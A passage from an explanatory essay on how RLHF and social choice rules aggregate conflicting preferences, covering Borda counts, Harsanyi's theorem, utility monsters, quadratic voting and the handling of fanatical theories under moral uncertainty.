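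Equivalently, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an output with that output's percentile in the person's ranking of all the outputs, then averages the percentiles. A utility of 1,000 counts no more than any other first place. This is why the low-income students' great need has so little effect, and why the one person who strongly wants C does not get it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extreme preferences more weight would help the students, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

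Pooling does not always distort the ranking. If people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every output, and independently across outputs, the fitted reward normally ranks outputs by average utility. Differences of taste with no pattern might come close to meeting these conditions, but disagreement over the Pell Grant does not, because a few people gain a lot from it and many lose a little.

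### Which axioms fail

In social choice theory, an axiom is a condition that a reasonable aggregation rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) tests the reward-modelling step of RLHF against two axioms, and Rawat sets out the proof. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank one output above another if every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the majority ranking whenever the majority votes on each pair form a single ranking that the reward model can express.

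In the policy B′ example, majorities rank the policies A, B, B′, C, but the Borda count puts B first, which violates pairwise majority consistency. The Borda count cannot violate Pareto optimality, because an output that everyone prefers to another always has the higher count. Ge and colleagues show that Pareto optimality fails too when the reward must be a weighted sum of an output's features, as it was for the self-driving car.

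Their construction has two groups of voters and outputs with two features. The larger group likes the first feature a little and the second enormously, while the smaller group dislikes the first. If one of two nearly identical outputs has slightly less of the first feature and a trace more of the second, both groups prefer it, the larger group because of the second feature and the smaller group because of the first. But the comparisons don't show how strongly the larger group likes the second feature. The fitted reward model gives the first feature a positive weight and the second too low a weight, a combination that no voter holds, and it ranks the output both groups prefer below the other. This happens with a whole class of fitting methods, including the standard Bradley–Terry fit.

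This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often deployed reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues propose a fix that satisfies both axioms. It ranks outputs by how many rivals each one beats in majority votes, and never places an output above one that everyone prefers to it. This does little to help a minority with a lot at stake, because pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking to follow majority preferences more faithfully. A beats both of its rivals, so it would come first.

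### Measurements on human and simulated raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on a public dataset in which some human raters had judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, compared with 52.4 per cent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. So pooling gave neither group of raters what it had asked for, although the conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two communities.

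The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide spread suggests that raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's data. When the researchers scored each output by the low end of its spread, one version rated the harmful answer higher on only 13.4 per cent of the prompts, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This cautious scoring suits harmful content, where one side's objection should usually win, but it doesn't settle cases where each side strongly objects to the other's answer.

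Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed ones, and another technical, formal ones. A single reward model trained on the pooled feedback agreed with the best-served group's judgements 56.2 per cent of the time and with the worst-served group's 40.3 per cent. They then sorted the feedback into three clusters and trained a reward model for each, a simple form of personalisation. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

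Each group had 20 members, so there was no majority in the usual sense, although the paper presents this as a majority dominating minorities. The pooled model's overall accuracy was also below the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses, which suggests that it was a poor model as well as an unfair one. The researchers never trained a chatbot on any of these rewards. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that one simple reward model can serve groups with conflicting tastes badly and unequally.

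In *Hidden Consensus*, a study in Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to judge whether chatbot responses were acceptable, instead of picking a favourite. Each of 107 prompts had three responses and three raters. For 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two raters. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. Under that method, the responses in one of the three positions won on only 14 prompts, although a majority of raters accepted them on 73.

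The 79 per cent figure is less striking given that participants accepted about 65 per cent of the responses they rated. If every rating had been an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. In 44 prompts, responses tied for first place and an arbitrary tie-break picked the winner. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they present the study as a diagnosis, not a survey of Malaysian opinion. The discarded responses also had majority support, so the study provides little direct evidence about outvoted minorities. Its more useful lesson is that developers who ask only for forced comparisons cannot learn whether the sixty find B perfectly acceptable. A developer who knew that they did would have a good reason to choose B.

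Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest to measuring who fares badly when preferences are aggregated. They used the fitted preferences of 2,387 annotators to calculate how each would fare under different rules for choosing chatbot responses. Some annotators would fare worse under RLHF than if responses were picked at random. The same was true under a randomised dictatorship and under the rule that maximises total welfare, so dropping RLHF would not by itself protect them. The calculations rely on a simplified model of each person's preferences, and nobody observed the annotators using the resulting systems.

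### Can a better estimator find the average?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, keep average utility as the goal and try to estimate it better. They start from an example in which option 1 is better than option 2 by one unit of utility for 70 per cent of users and worse by M units for the other 30 per cent. Option 1 has the higher average utility only if M is less than 7/3, yet the standard RLHF estimate favours it however large M is. If M is 100, choosing option 1 over option 2 lowers average utility by 29.3 units.

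Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for how much weight each user gets, assuming that output features follow a bell curve. Users who answer almost at random get the most weight for each unit of preference, and users who answer consistently get less. As a user's preference grows stronger, this weight falls roughly in proportion, so the user's total pull on the estimate levels off. People with very strong preferences therefore count about as much as other decided people, and the paper goes too far in concluding that the users who care most are ignored in the limit.

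The sign estimator trains the reward model only to predict which option most labels favour in each comparison, whereas the standard method trains it to match the share of labels each option receives. Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In tests on simulated personas modelled on real users, which did not require symmetry, it reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent.

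That is a real improvement for a small change to the software. But the symmetry assumption excludes the problem discussed here, in which a majority outvotes a minority with a larger total interest. This can't happen when preferences are symmetric, because the majority and the average then always favour the same option. In the 70–30 example, preferences are lopsided, and about 51 per cent of the labels favour option 1 even after allowing for errors. The sign estimator follows those labels, so it also chooses option 1.

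### Why Nash learning still gives a solid majority everything

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that users might get only a quarter of the average utility that was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, a user with the strongest possible preference picks the option they prefer 99.3 per cent of the time, while a user who barely cares chooses almost at random.

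If each user gives a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or 2.5 at β = 5. Distortion rises with β because reliable users reveal less about how strongly they feel. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when nothing limits how far training can move the system. When the system must stay close to a reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which outputs to compare, it has no upper limit. The researchers built these worst cases to test the methods, so a typical chatbot may do far better.

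Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee of about β/2, with or without a reference model. Munos and colleagues proposed it partly to serve groups with varied preferences. It replaces the single reward score with a game in which two players each propose an output. A player's payoff is the share of comparisons favouring their output minus the share favouring the opponent's. The system learns a mix of outputs that no opponent can beat on average. Without a reference model, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks an option at random with probabilities taken from the same game.

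A maximal lottery often chooses one option with certainty. In the game between the three policies, A earns 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 against B and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 against C. A player who always proposes A never loses on average, and any other strategy loses to it, so the lottery gives A a probability of 1. It would do the same if A had beaten B by 51 to 49. The lottery randomises only when no option beats all the others, as when majority preferences run in a cycle. If a majority agrees on its favourite output and its members mark it reliably, that output beats all the others and the majority gets it every time. RLHF at λ = 0.1 gives a 51 per cent majority its answer about 60 per cent of the time, while a maximal lottery always does. Keeping the system close to a reference model would soften this, but the amount would depend on the reference model and not on what the minority stands to lose.

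A method with low distortion can still favour the majority every time, because distortion measures only how well people do on average. Suppose the same 51 people outvote the same 49 on every question, and everyone has an equal stake. The majority's answer then gives the best available average each time, so the method's distortion on these questions is 1, the best possible score, even though the 49 never get an answer they want. MaxMin-RLHF is one attempt to change the goal, by training for the worst-off group instead of the average.

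## When a few strong preferences decide for everyone

The most direct way to account for what a minority stands to lose is to add up everyone's utilities. In a choice between policies A and B, the sum favours B if forty people gain a combined 320 units from it and the other sixty lose a combined 60. The main argument for adding utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which set out to prove that anyone who chooses rationally under uncertainty and respects preferences that everyone shares must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities.

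### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a planner, who could be a government, an AI system or anyone else judging what is best overall. The planner has to rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the premises as follows:

- Each person's ranking of gambles fits expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.
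- The planner's ranking of gambles fits the same theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, the planner ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone. This is the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out).

The planner's ranking therefore has the form W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x), where each weight aᵢ is positive. Harsanyi's own version used a weaker Pareto principle that allows negative weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports that his proof contained a mistake, which later proofs avoid.

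In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain why the planner adds up people's preferences. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. In one gamble, both get their favourite fruit if a coin lands heads and a coconut if it lands tails. In another, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, while Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Both gambles give each person an even chance of their favourite fruit or a coconut, so the planner must rank them equally. If the outcome where both get coconuts has a value of zero, then the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

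A planner who combines utilities by a rule other than addition can end up having to either overrule a preference that everyone shares or violate expected utility theory. Suppose the planner multiplies two people's utilities. Outcome P gives them 10 and 0, Q gives them 0 and 10, and R gives them 4 each. The products are 0, 0 and 16, so the planner ranks R first. But a coin toss between P and Q gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both prefer the toss to R. If the planner picks the toss to satisfy them, it prefers a gamble between P and Q to R even though it ranks R above both, which expected utility theory forbids.

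The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to AI and warns that an AI using any other rule can make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.)

Someone who cares about equality can reject the warning, because the toss always leaves one person with 10 and the other with nothing, and the planner knows this in advance. As Greaves notes, anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has a principled reason to reject the ex ante Pareto principle. Other critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, doubt that the planner should follow expected utility theory, since a fair toss between P and Q may be better than handing the prize to one person. The theorem also depends on everyone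 using the same probabilities, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to machine learning, notes that it fails when people rely on their own subjective ones. These objections are serious, but they also show that giving up adding means rejecting at least one of the theorem's assumptions.

### The weights and the common scale

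Harsanyi's premises do not fix the weights, and the choice among the three policies depends on them. If every weight is 1, C wins. If the one person who wants C has a weight of 0.4 and everyone else has a weight of 1, B scores 474.6 and C scores 449.5. If each of the sixty has a weight of 7 and everyone else has a weight of 1, A scores 1,300, C scores 1,229.5, and B scores 1,200. A planner could therefore choose any of the three policies and still satisfy all of the premises.

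Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Applying this principle requires comparing well-being between people, and the theorem does not supply those comparisons. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise finds that such a theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of people's utilities already has an independent meaning.

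Whatever the weights are, they must stay the same in every situation, so a planner who accepts the premises can't give someone full weight in everyday decisions and less weight only when that person wants something extreme. Relaxing the premises slightly does not help much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto principle lead to a rule close to a weighted sum.

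Sen raised a separate problem: utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose everyone's utility is the square of their well-being. They would then like risk, preferring an even chance of 0 or 10 units of well-being to a certain 7. The one person's utility of 1,000 under C would correspond to only about 32 units of well-being, the square root of 1,000. Total well-being would be about 205 under B and 102 under C, although C would still have the larger sum of utilities.

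Greaves replies that "twice as much well-being" had no precise meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one by using gambles. This is a reasonable defence of calling his conclusion utilitarian. But the other 99 people would be hard to persuade that they should accept C because someone likes taking risks.

### Why protecting the forty lets one person win

With equal weights, members of a smaller minority must each gain more to outweigh the majority's loss, but a large enough gain always does. The forty gain enough when B replaces A. One person against 99 must gain more than 99 times the others' average loss. When C replaces B, that person gains 991 units, about 233 times the average loss.

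Because of this sensitivity, adding utilities saves thirty-nine of the forty from losing eight units each under A, but then makes each of them lose 8.5 units when C replaces B. Anyone who objects to A on their behalf needs to explain why C is better.

The explanation depends on where the 1,000 comes from:

- C might transform the person's own life, for example by curing an illness.
- The person might have a strong conviction about how the other 99 should live.
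- The person might have exaggerated.
- The scale might have turned an ordinary preference into a large number.

The sum treats all of these cases alike.

### A real gain

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose an apple gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and gives the monster 100, however many apples it has already eaten. Total pleasure is greatest if the monster gets every apple. The same reasoning applies to everything else people have, and eventually to their lives. Nozick considered this an embarrassment for utilitarianism.

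A utilitarian can reply that the monster's pleasure is as real as anyone else's, and that giving the apple to an ordinary person produces 99 fewer units of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit added that nobody can really imagine a being with a million times the utility of a very well-off person. People may picture a greedy human instead, and their disgust may be a response to the greed. The online essay *Humans are utility monsters* argues that most people have always deferred to utility monsters of their own. Even if that is true, the practice could still be unjust.

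It matters whether the gain relieves suffering. In the original example, C raises the one person from 9, the highest anyone else gets under B, to 1,000. If C ended years of agony instead, it might raise the person from −982 to 9. Both gains are 991 units, so they have the same effect on the sum. Harsanyi (2008) explained in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that utilitarianism needs a common unit for comparing gains but not a common zero point.

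Letting the person in agony decide is reasonable, because the other 99 would be guilty of tyranny of the majority if they outvoted that person to keep their own much smaller benefits. Someone who is already as well off as everyone else has a weaker claim, although a strict utilitarian would treat the two claims the same. For humans, very large gains probably come more often from escaping terrible suffering than from an unusual capacity for pleasure. A rule that ignored all extreme numbers would therefore most harm people in desperate need.

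### A conviction about how others should live

Now suppose the one person wants C because it would stop the AI system from helping anyone break the rules of that person's religion. The preference may be sincere, and the person's choices between gambles might again give C a utility of 1,000. But C might not make the person any happier or healthier.

Whether Harsanyi's theorem supports counting this preference depends on how one reads the theorem. Harsanyi wrote about people's preferences, which a religious conviction can shape. Greaves, like Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, interprets each person's ranking as being about what is better for that person. On this reading, the preference counts only to the extent that satisfying it improves the believer's own life.

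This is the clearest case of fanatical influence. The other 99 people would lose control over part of their own lives because one person cares so much, and caring a great deal is no evidence of being right. (A fanatical moral theory can dominate an uncertain person's decisions in a similar way, by claiming that enormous value is at stake.)

Some strong convictions about other people's conduct are right, as the abolitionists' were. But anyone who counted the enslaved people's interests would not have needed to count the abolitionists' feelings too. Such convictions are harder to dismiss when they concern victims whose interests are not counted, such as animals or future generations. Excluding preferences about other people's lives could then mean ignoring the victims' only advocates.

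### An artefact of the scale

People's choices between gambles don't fix the unit of their utility scale, so whoever combines the scales has to choose one. Suppose a developer sets the utility gap between options A and B to 1 for everyone. One person has an ordinary preference for C over A, worth 8 units on a comparable scale, but is almost indifferent between A and B, with a gap of only 0.008. Dividing by 0.008 turns the 8 into 1,000. Letting this number determine the group's choice would be a plain error, since the person doesn't gain an unusual amount from C or claim to.

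In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people and uses the smallest increase in happiness someone can notice to help make them. This increase could serve as a common unit if it had the same value for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a person who notices finer differences would then count as gaining more from the same improvement in income. Normalisation, another possible remedy, could rescale everyone's preferences to the same range, but it can also erase real differences in how much people have at stake.

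### Exaggerated reports and priced votes

People also have a reason to lie if an AI system adds up the numbers they report. Suppose Ann gains 3 units from option X and Bob gains 5 units from option Y. If both are honest, Y wins by 5 to 3. Ann can change the result by reporting 6, so that she gains 3 units and Bob misses out on 5. Bob can answer with 7, and if there is no limit on what they can report, the choice goes to whoever reports the larger number.

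Limiting reports to 100 creates a different problem, because Ann and Bob would both report 100 and the numbers would no longer show who cares more. In the choice between A and B, the sixty would each report 100 for A and the forty would each report 100 for B. A would win by 6,000 to 4,000, so exaggeration would turn the sum back into majority rule.

It can be hard to tell who is exaggerating. Harsanyi gives the example of people who claim to greatly enjoy a very obscure form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy himself. He might have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such comparisons. That seems too optimistic for a chatbot that has to handle religious and cultural disputes among millions of users.

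Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed, is meant to discourage exaggeration by charging for votes. The total cost rises with the square of the number of votes a person buys, so each vote costs more than the last. Suppose that v votes cost 0.05 × v² units of utility, that winning is worth 3 units to Ann and 5 to Bob, and that each expects every vote to raise their chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A vote is then worth 0.3 units to Ann and 0.5 to Bob. Ann's third vote costs 0.25 and her fourth would cost 0.35, so she stops at three. Bob likewise stops at five. If Ann bought three more votes to overtake him, she would pay an extra 1.35 units for votes worth 0.9 to her.

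Each person therefore buys votes in proportion to their stake in the outcome, as long as everyone expects a vote to have the same effect. This discourages exaggeration but doesn't limit the influence of sincere extreme preferences. If all 100 people could buy votes in proportion to their stakes, the one person would buy 991 votes for C for every 421.5 that the others together bought for B. If they paid in money, the price of a vote would also matter less to the rich than to the poor.

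Many versions avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of credits to spend across many decisions. If each person has 100 credits and casting v votes takes v² credits, nobody can cast more than ten votes on one decision. Eleven people could then block C by spending one credit each. The forty could cast 400 votes for B by spending all their credits. To outvote them, each of the sixty would have to spend more than 44 credits on a policy they only slightly prefer.

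Equal budgets would therefore protect the forty without letting the one person decide, at least if the sixty preferred to spend their credits on other issues. But someone in agony would have the same budget and would lose to the same eleven people. Anyone who can create fake accounts also has an advantage, because one account needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten accounts can cast one vote each for ten credits in total.

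### The case for cardinal feedback

Developers could avoid exaggerated numbers by asking people only which of two outputs they prefer. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method based only on such comparisons can always find the model a developer likes best. They argue that developers need cardinal feedback, which measures how strong preferences are, despite its difficulties.

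Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, and each model gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers could agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so a training method would have to select the same model for both, even though one developer would prefer the other model. Whitfill and Slocum stress that they are studying one developer's priorities, not conflicts between people, but their argument has the same structure as the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that comparisons cannot show whether the sixty or the forty have more at stake.

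The standard RLHF model estimates how strong a preference is from how often people choose one output over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. People make these two choices at nearly the same rate, but getting the medical advice right matters far more.

Five labellers said how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, making more than 25,000 such judgements in total. They reported that each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a simple comparison. In one experiment, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. A version of direct preference optimisation that used the amounts labellers would pay favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401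 cases, compared with 83 per cent for the ordinary version.

Training a chatbot on the payment data gave more mixed results. On new comparisons, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6 per cent with payments and 51.1 per cent without). When comparisons were weighted by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. The ordinary method did better on questions of style. One would expect this pattern if the payments directed training towards the more important improvements, though the advantage is modest.

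The payments would need more work before developers could use them to compare stakes between people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's answers, which puts everyone on a similar scale. This is harmless when the aim is to learn one developer's priorities, but it would hide that one group of users has much more at stake overall. Using the original dollar amounts would favour people with more money. In the college-advice chatbot example, a richer student might pay $50 to avoid irrelevant information about grants, while a poorer student who badly needed that information could afford only $5.

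The labellers also stated hypothetical amounts and had no obvious reason to inflate them. Users would have one if larger amounts gave them more influence over a system they relied on. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying two other ways to measure the strength of preferences: payments from a fixed budget and choices between lotteries. A fixed budget would discourage exaggeration, since a user who overstated one preference would have less left for the others. But it would also limit how strongly a user with one overwhelming need could express it.

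## Fanaticism in the theory of moral uncertainty

A similar conflict between numbers and stakes arises when one person is unsure which moral theory is true and has to combine the theories' rankings into one choice. Theories take the place of people, and the person's credence in each theory, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, takes the place of votes. If only credence counts, a theory on which little is at stake can override a slightly less credible one on which a great deal is at stake. If stakes count without limit, a theory the person barely believes can settle every choice. Philosophers working on this problem have formally defined fanaticism and proved results about which rules avoid it.

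### Choosing between moral theories

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the most prominent rule for acting under moral uncertainty. An act's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the moral reasons for it if that theory is true. If the person has credence cᵢ in theory i, and tᵢ(x) is the choiceworthiness of act x on that theory, then MEC chooses the act with the highest value of

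EC(x) = c₁t₁(x) + c₂t₂(x) + … + cₙtₙ(x).

Expected choiceworthiness is Harsanyi's weighted sum with credences as the weights. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of someone who could tell a lie to avoid a moment of social awkwardness. The person has a credence of one third in Kant's ethics, on which telling the truth is worth 10 and lying is worth −100. The other two thirds is in utilitarianism, on which telling the truth is worth 1 and lying is worth 2. Telling the truth then has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and lying has −32, so a person who maximizes expected choiceworthiness should tell the truth, despite thinking that lying is probably right.

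MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this kind of trade-off with the case of Susan, who is choosing a medicine and is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is permissible if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The reverse is true of a second option. A third is slightly wrong either way. This compromise seems sensible, but Susan would never choose it if she picked one theory and followed it.

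They also argue that moral doubt should not need a special rule. Someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of π should bet as if it has a one in ten chance of being 7, even though the digit is already fixed. A person who wonders whether eating chicken is wrong may not know whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally. It would be odd if the right decision depended on which it was.

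MEC requires a common scale across theories, just as adding utilities requires one across people. *Moral Uncertainty* proposes a scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of any particular theory. A theory can then have "amplified" versions, which rank acts identically but multiply the stakes by some number, and a person must decide how much credence to give each version. The book acknowledges that some theories may only rank acts. Kant's ethics, for example, may imply that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help, but not by how much.

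### Ross's objection

The philosopher Jacob Ross raised the problem of fanaticism in a 2006 article, *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*. If one theory puts vastly more at stake than the others, MEC can require a person to follow it even if they are almost certain it is false.

*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the objection with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which saving the lives is worth 10 and the harm is worth −0.01, so lying is worth 9.99. He has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which no consequences can justify a lie. The natural value for a wrong that nothing can outweigh is minus infinity. Multiplying minus infinity by 0.01, or by any other positive credence, still gives minus infinity, so under MEC Doug should let the ten people die.

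Ross considered two replies: a defender of MEC could accept the conclusion, or could hold that nobody should give a fanatical theory more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both. A credence of zero would mean that no evidence could change Doug's mind, and even an infinitesimal one seems overconfident when serious philosophers such as Kant, on some readings, have held absolutist views. Accepting the conclusion doesn't help either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong, and some chance of being infinitely right on yet other theories. They write that the problem "simply breaks MEC", since neither option has a defined expected value.

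Their main answer is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble for decisions under uncertainty about ordinary facts, so whatever solves the problem there should also work for moral theories. They add two remedies specific to morality. One is to treat absolutism as only ranking the options and to use the Borda count, weighted by credence. This stops fanaticism, but with only two options it turns MEC into majority rule, because the option with more credence behind it wins. Lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01 in Doug's case, and it would also win by 0.51 to 0.49, however much the less credible theory put at stake.

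The other remedy changes the common scale. Doug could assume that utilitarianism and absolutism agree about the wrongness of a lie, rather than about the value of saving a life. Under utilitarianism, saving the ten is then far more important than avoiding the lie, even though avoiding the lie is infinitely important. Doug might be unsure which comparison is correct, but if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is even a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, he should lie under MEC. This is the right verdict for an unsettling reason, since the outcome now depends on the even higher stakes of a theory in which he has perhaps 0.01 per cent credence.

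### A robot in a burning building

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) applies the objection to machines. Its example is a firefighting robot in a hallway between two rooms. Human firefighters will arrive in about five minutes, and until then the robot can deal with only one room. The room on the right is on fire, and the robot can see a collapsed person inside who will die without help. The door to the room on the left is closed, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the four people who live there are inside.

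The robot's version of utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people instead of one. Its version of deontology, a family of theories based on duties, favours the right room, because under that theory the robot has a near-absolute duty to rescue someone who is visibly about to die. Neither option is good on either theory, so all the values are negative.

| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
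|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right. Utilitarianism has 99 times as much credence as deontology, but the options differ by 9,000 units on deontology and by only one unit on utilitarianism. Szabo and colleagues find this highly undesirable because the robot ignores the theory that the vast majority of its stakeholders accept.

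The result depends on the scale, as it can when one person outweighs everyone else in a sum of utilities. If the deontological values were −100 and −10, the theory would rank the options the same way, but the left room would win by −1.99 to −2.08. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale and argue that nobody can simply normalise the difference away. International law, for example, forbids torture whatever the consequences, and utilitarianism can also produce enormous numbers when it includes the far future. A defender of MEC can therefore reply that, if the numbers are right, turning left carries a 1 per cent risk of a wrong 9,000 times as serious as the one it avoids. Someone who still favours the left room may be doubting the number more than the rule, like someone who doubts the one person's 1,000 units.

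### A formal definition

It would be too strict to call a rule fanatical whenever a small share of credence makes the difference. Suppose that two theories have equal credence and exactly opposite values for the two rooms. A third theory, with a credence of 0.01, could reasonably break the tie. Szabo and colleagues therefore define fanaticism as a systematic weakness. Their definition has the following steps:

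- A set of theories is a *dominant subset* if the rule ranks the acts in the same way when it uses only those theories as when it uses all of them, but in a different way when it uses only the others.
- A rule is *k-fanatical*, for some k between 0 and 0.5, if for every starting set of theories and every set of acts, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that form a dominant subset.
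- A rule is *Pascalian* if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

They prove that MEC is Pascalian by constructing the dominant theory. This theory ranks another act above the one the other theories favour, and it spaces the acts widely enough to outweigh those theories despite its own low credence. In the robot's case, where the options differ by one unit on utilitarianism, an opposing theory with a credence of 0.01 needs a gap of more than 99 units, and one with a credence of one in a million needs more than 999,999. If the gap has no upper limit, a theory with any credence above zero can be dominant.

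Maximin is also Pascalian. It ignores credence, gives each act the lowest value that any theory assigns to it, and chooses the act whose lowest value is highest. It sends the robot to the right, because −1,000 is better than −10,000. A new theory determines the choice if it gives every act a lower value than any existing theory does. A theory that gives every act a very high value, however, does not affect the choice. If the deontological values were 1,000 for the left room and 2,000 for the right, the lowest values would both come from utilitarianism, and the robot would go left.

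Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. The *k-trimmed mean* ranks the theories by the value they give an act and removes theories from the bottom as long as their total credence is at most k. It does the same from the top, then takes the credence-weighted sum of the rest. With k = 0.1, it removes deontology when evaluating both of the robot's options, so the left room scores higher. They prove that the rule is not fanatical at any level up to k but is fanatical at every level above it.

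The *highest median* rule goes further and scores an act by its median value, where at most half of the credence belongs to theories that rate the act lower and at most half to theories that rate it higher. (If two values fit, the rule averages them.) The medians are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so the robot again goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not k-fanatical for any k.

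### What the proofs leave open

The result for the highest median is weaker than it may seem, because a single exception is enough to show that a rule is not k-fanatical. A k-fanatical rule must be open to domination in every starting situation. The exception in the proof is a situation in which one theory starts with all the credence and keeps more than half of it after others join. When credence is divided more evenly, a theory with a tiny share can still decide the outcome. In the following example, theories P and Q each have a credence of 0.495, and theory R has 0.01.

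| Act | P | Q | R | Median without R | Median with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without R, the highest median selects x, which seems right, since x is 10 units better than y on P and only one unit worse on Q. Adding R switches the selection to y, although R has 1 per cent of the credence and x and y differ by only 0.1 on it. R is a dominant subset here. The median reduces the influence of extreme theories, but it can give a great deal of influence to whichever theory lies in the middle.

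The trimmed mean has a different weakness, because it removes a theory either completely or not at all. With k = 0.1, a theory with a credence of 0.10 can be removed, while one with 0.11 counts in full and can dominate if its stakes are high enough. If two similar theories have credences of 0.06 each, removing both would exceed the limit, so the rule removes only the more extreme one and the other counts in full. The rule can even pick an act that every theory ranks as worse. Suppose that X, Y and Z have credences of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.75. They give act a the values −50, −40 and 10, and act b the values −51, −60 and 9, so a is better on every theory. For act a, X gives the lowest value but has too much credence to be removed, so all three values count and the total is −4. For act b, Y gives the lowest value and is removed, so the total is −0.9 and the rule picks b.

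Removing exactly 10 per cent of the credence from each end, counting only part of a theory's credence where necessary, would prevent this reversal. It would not change the basic choice of which extreme values to ignore.

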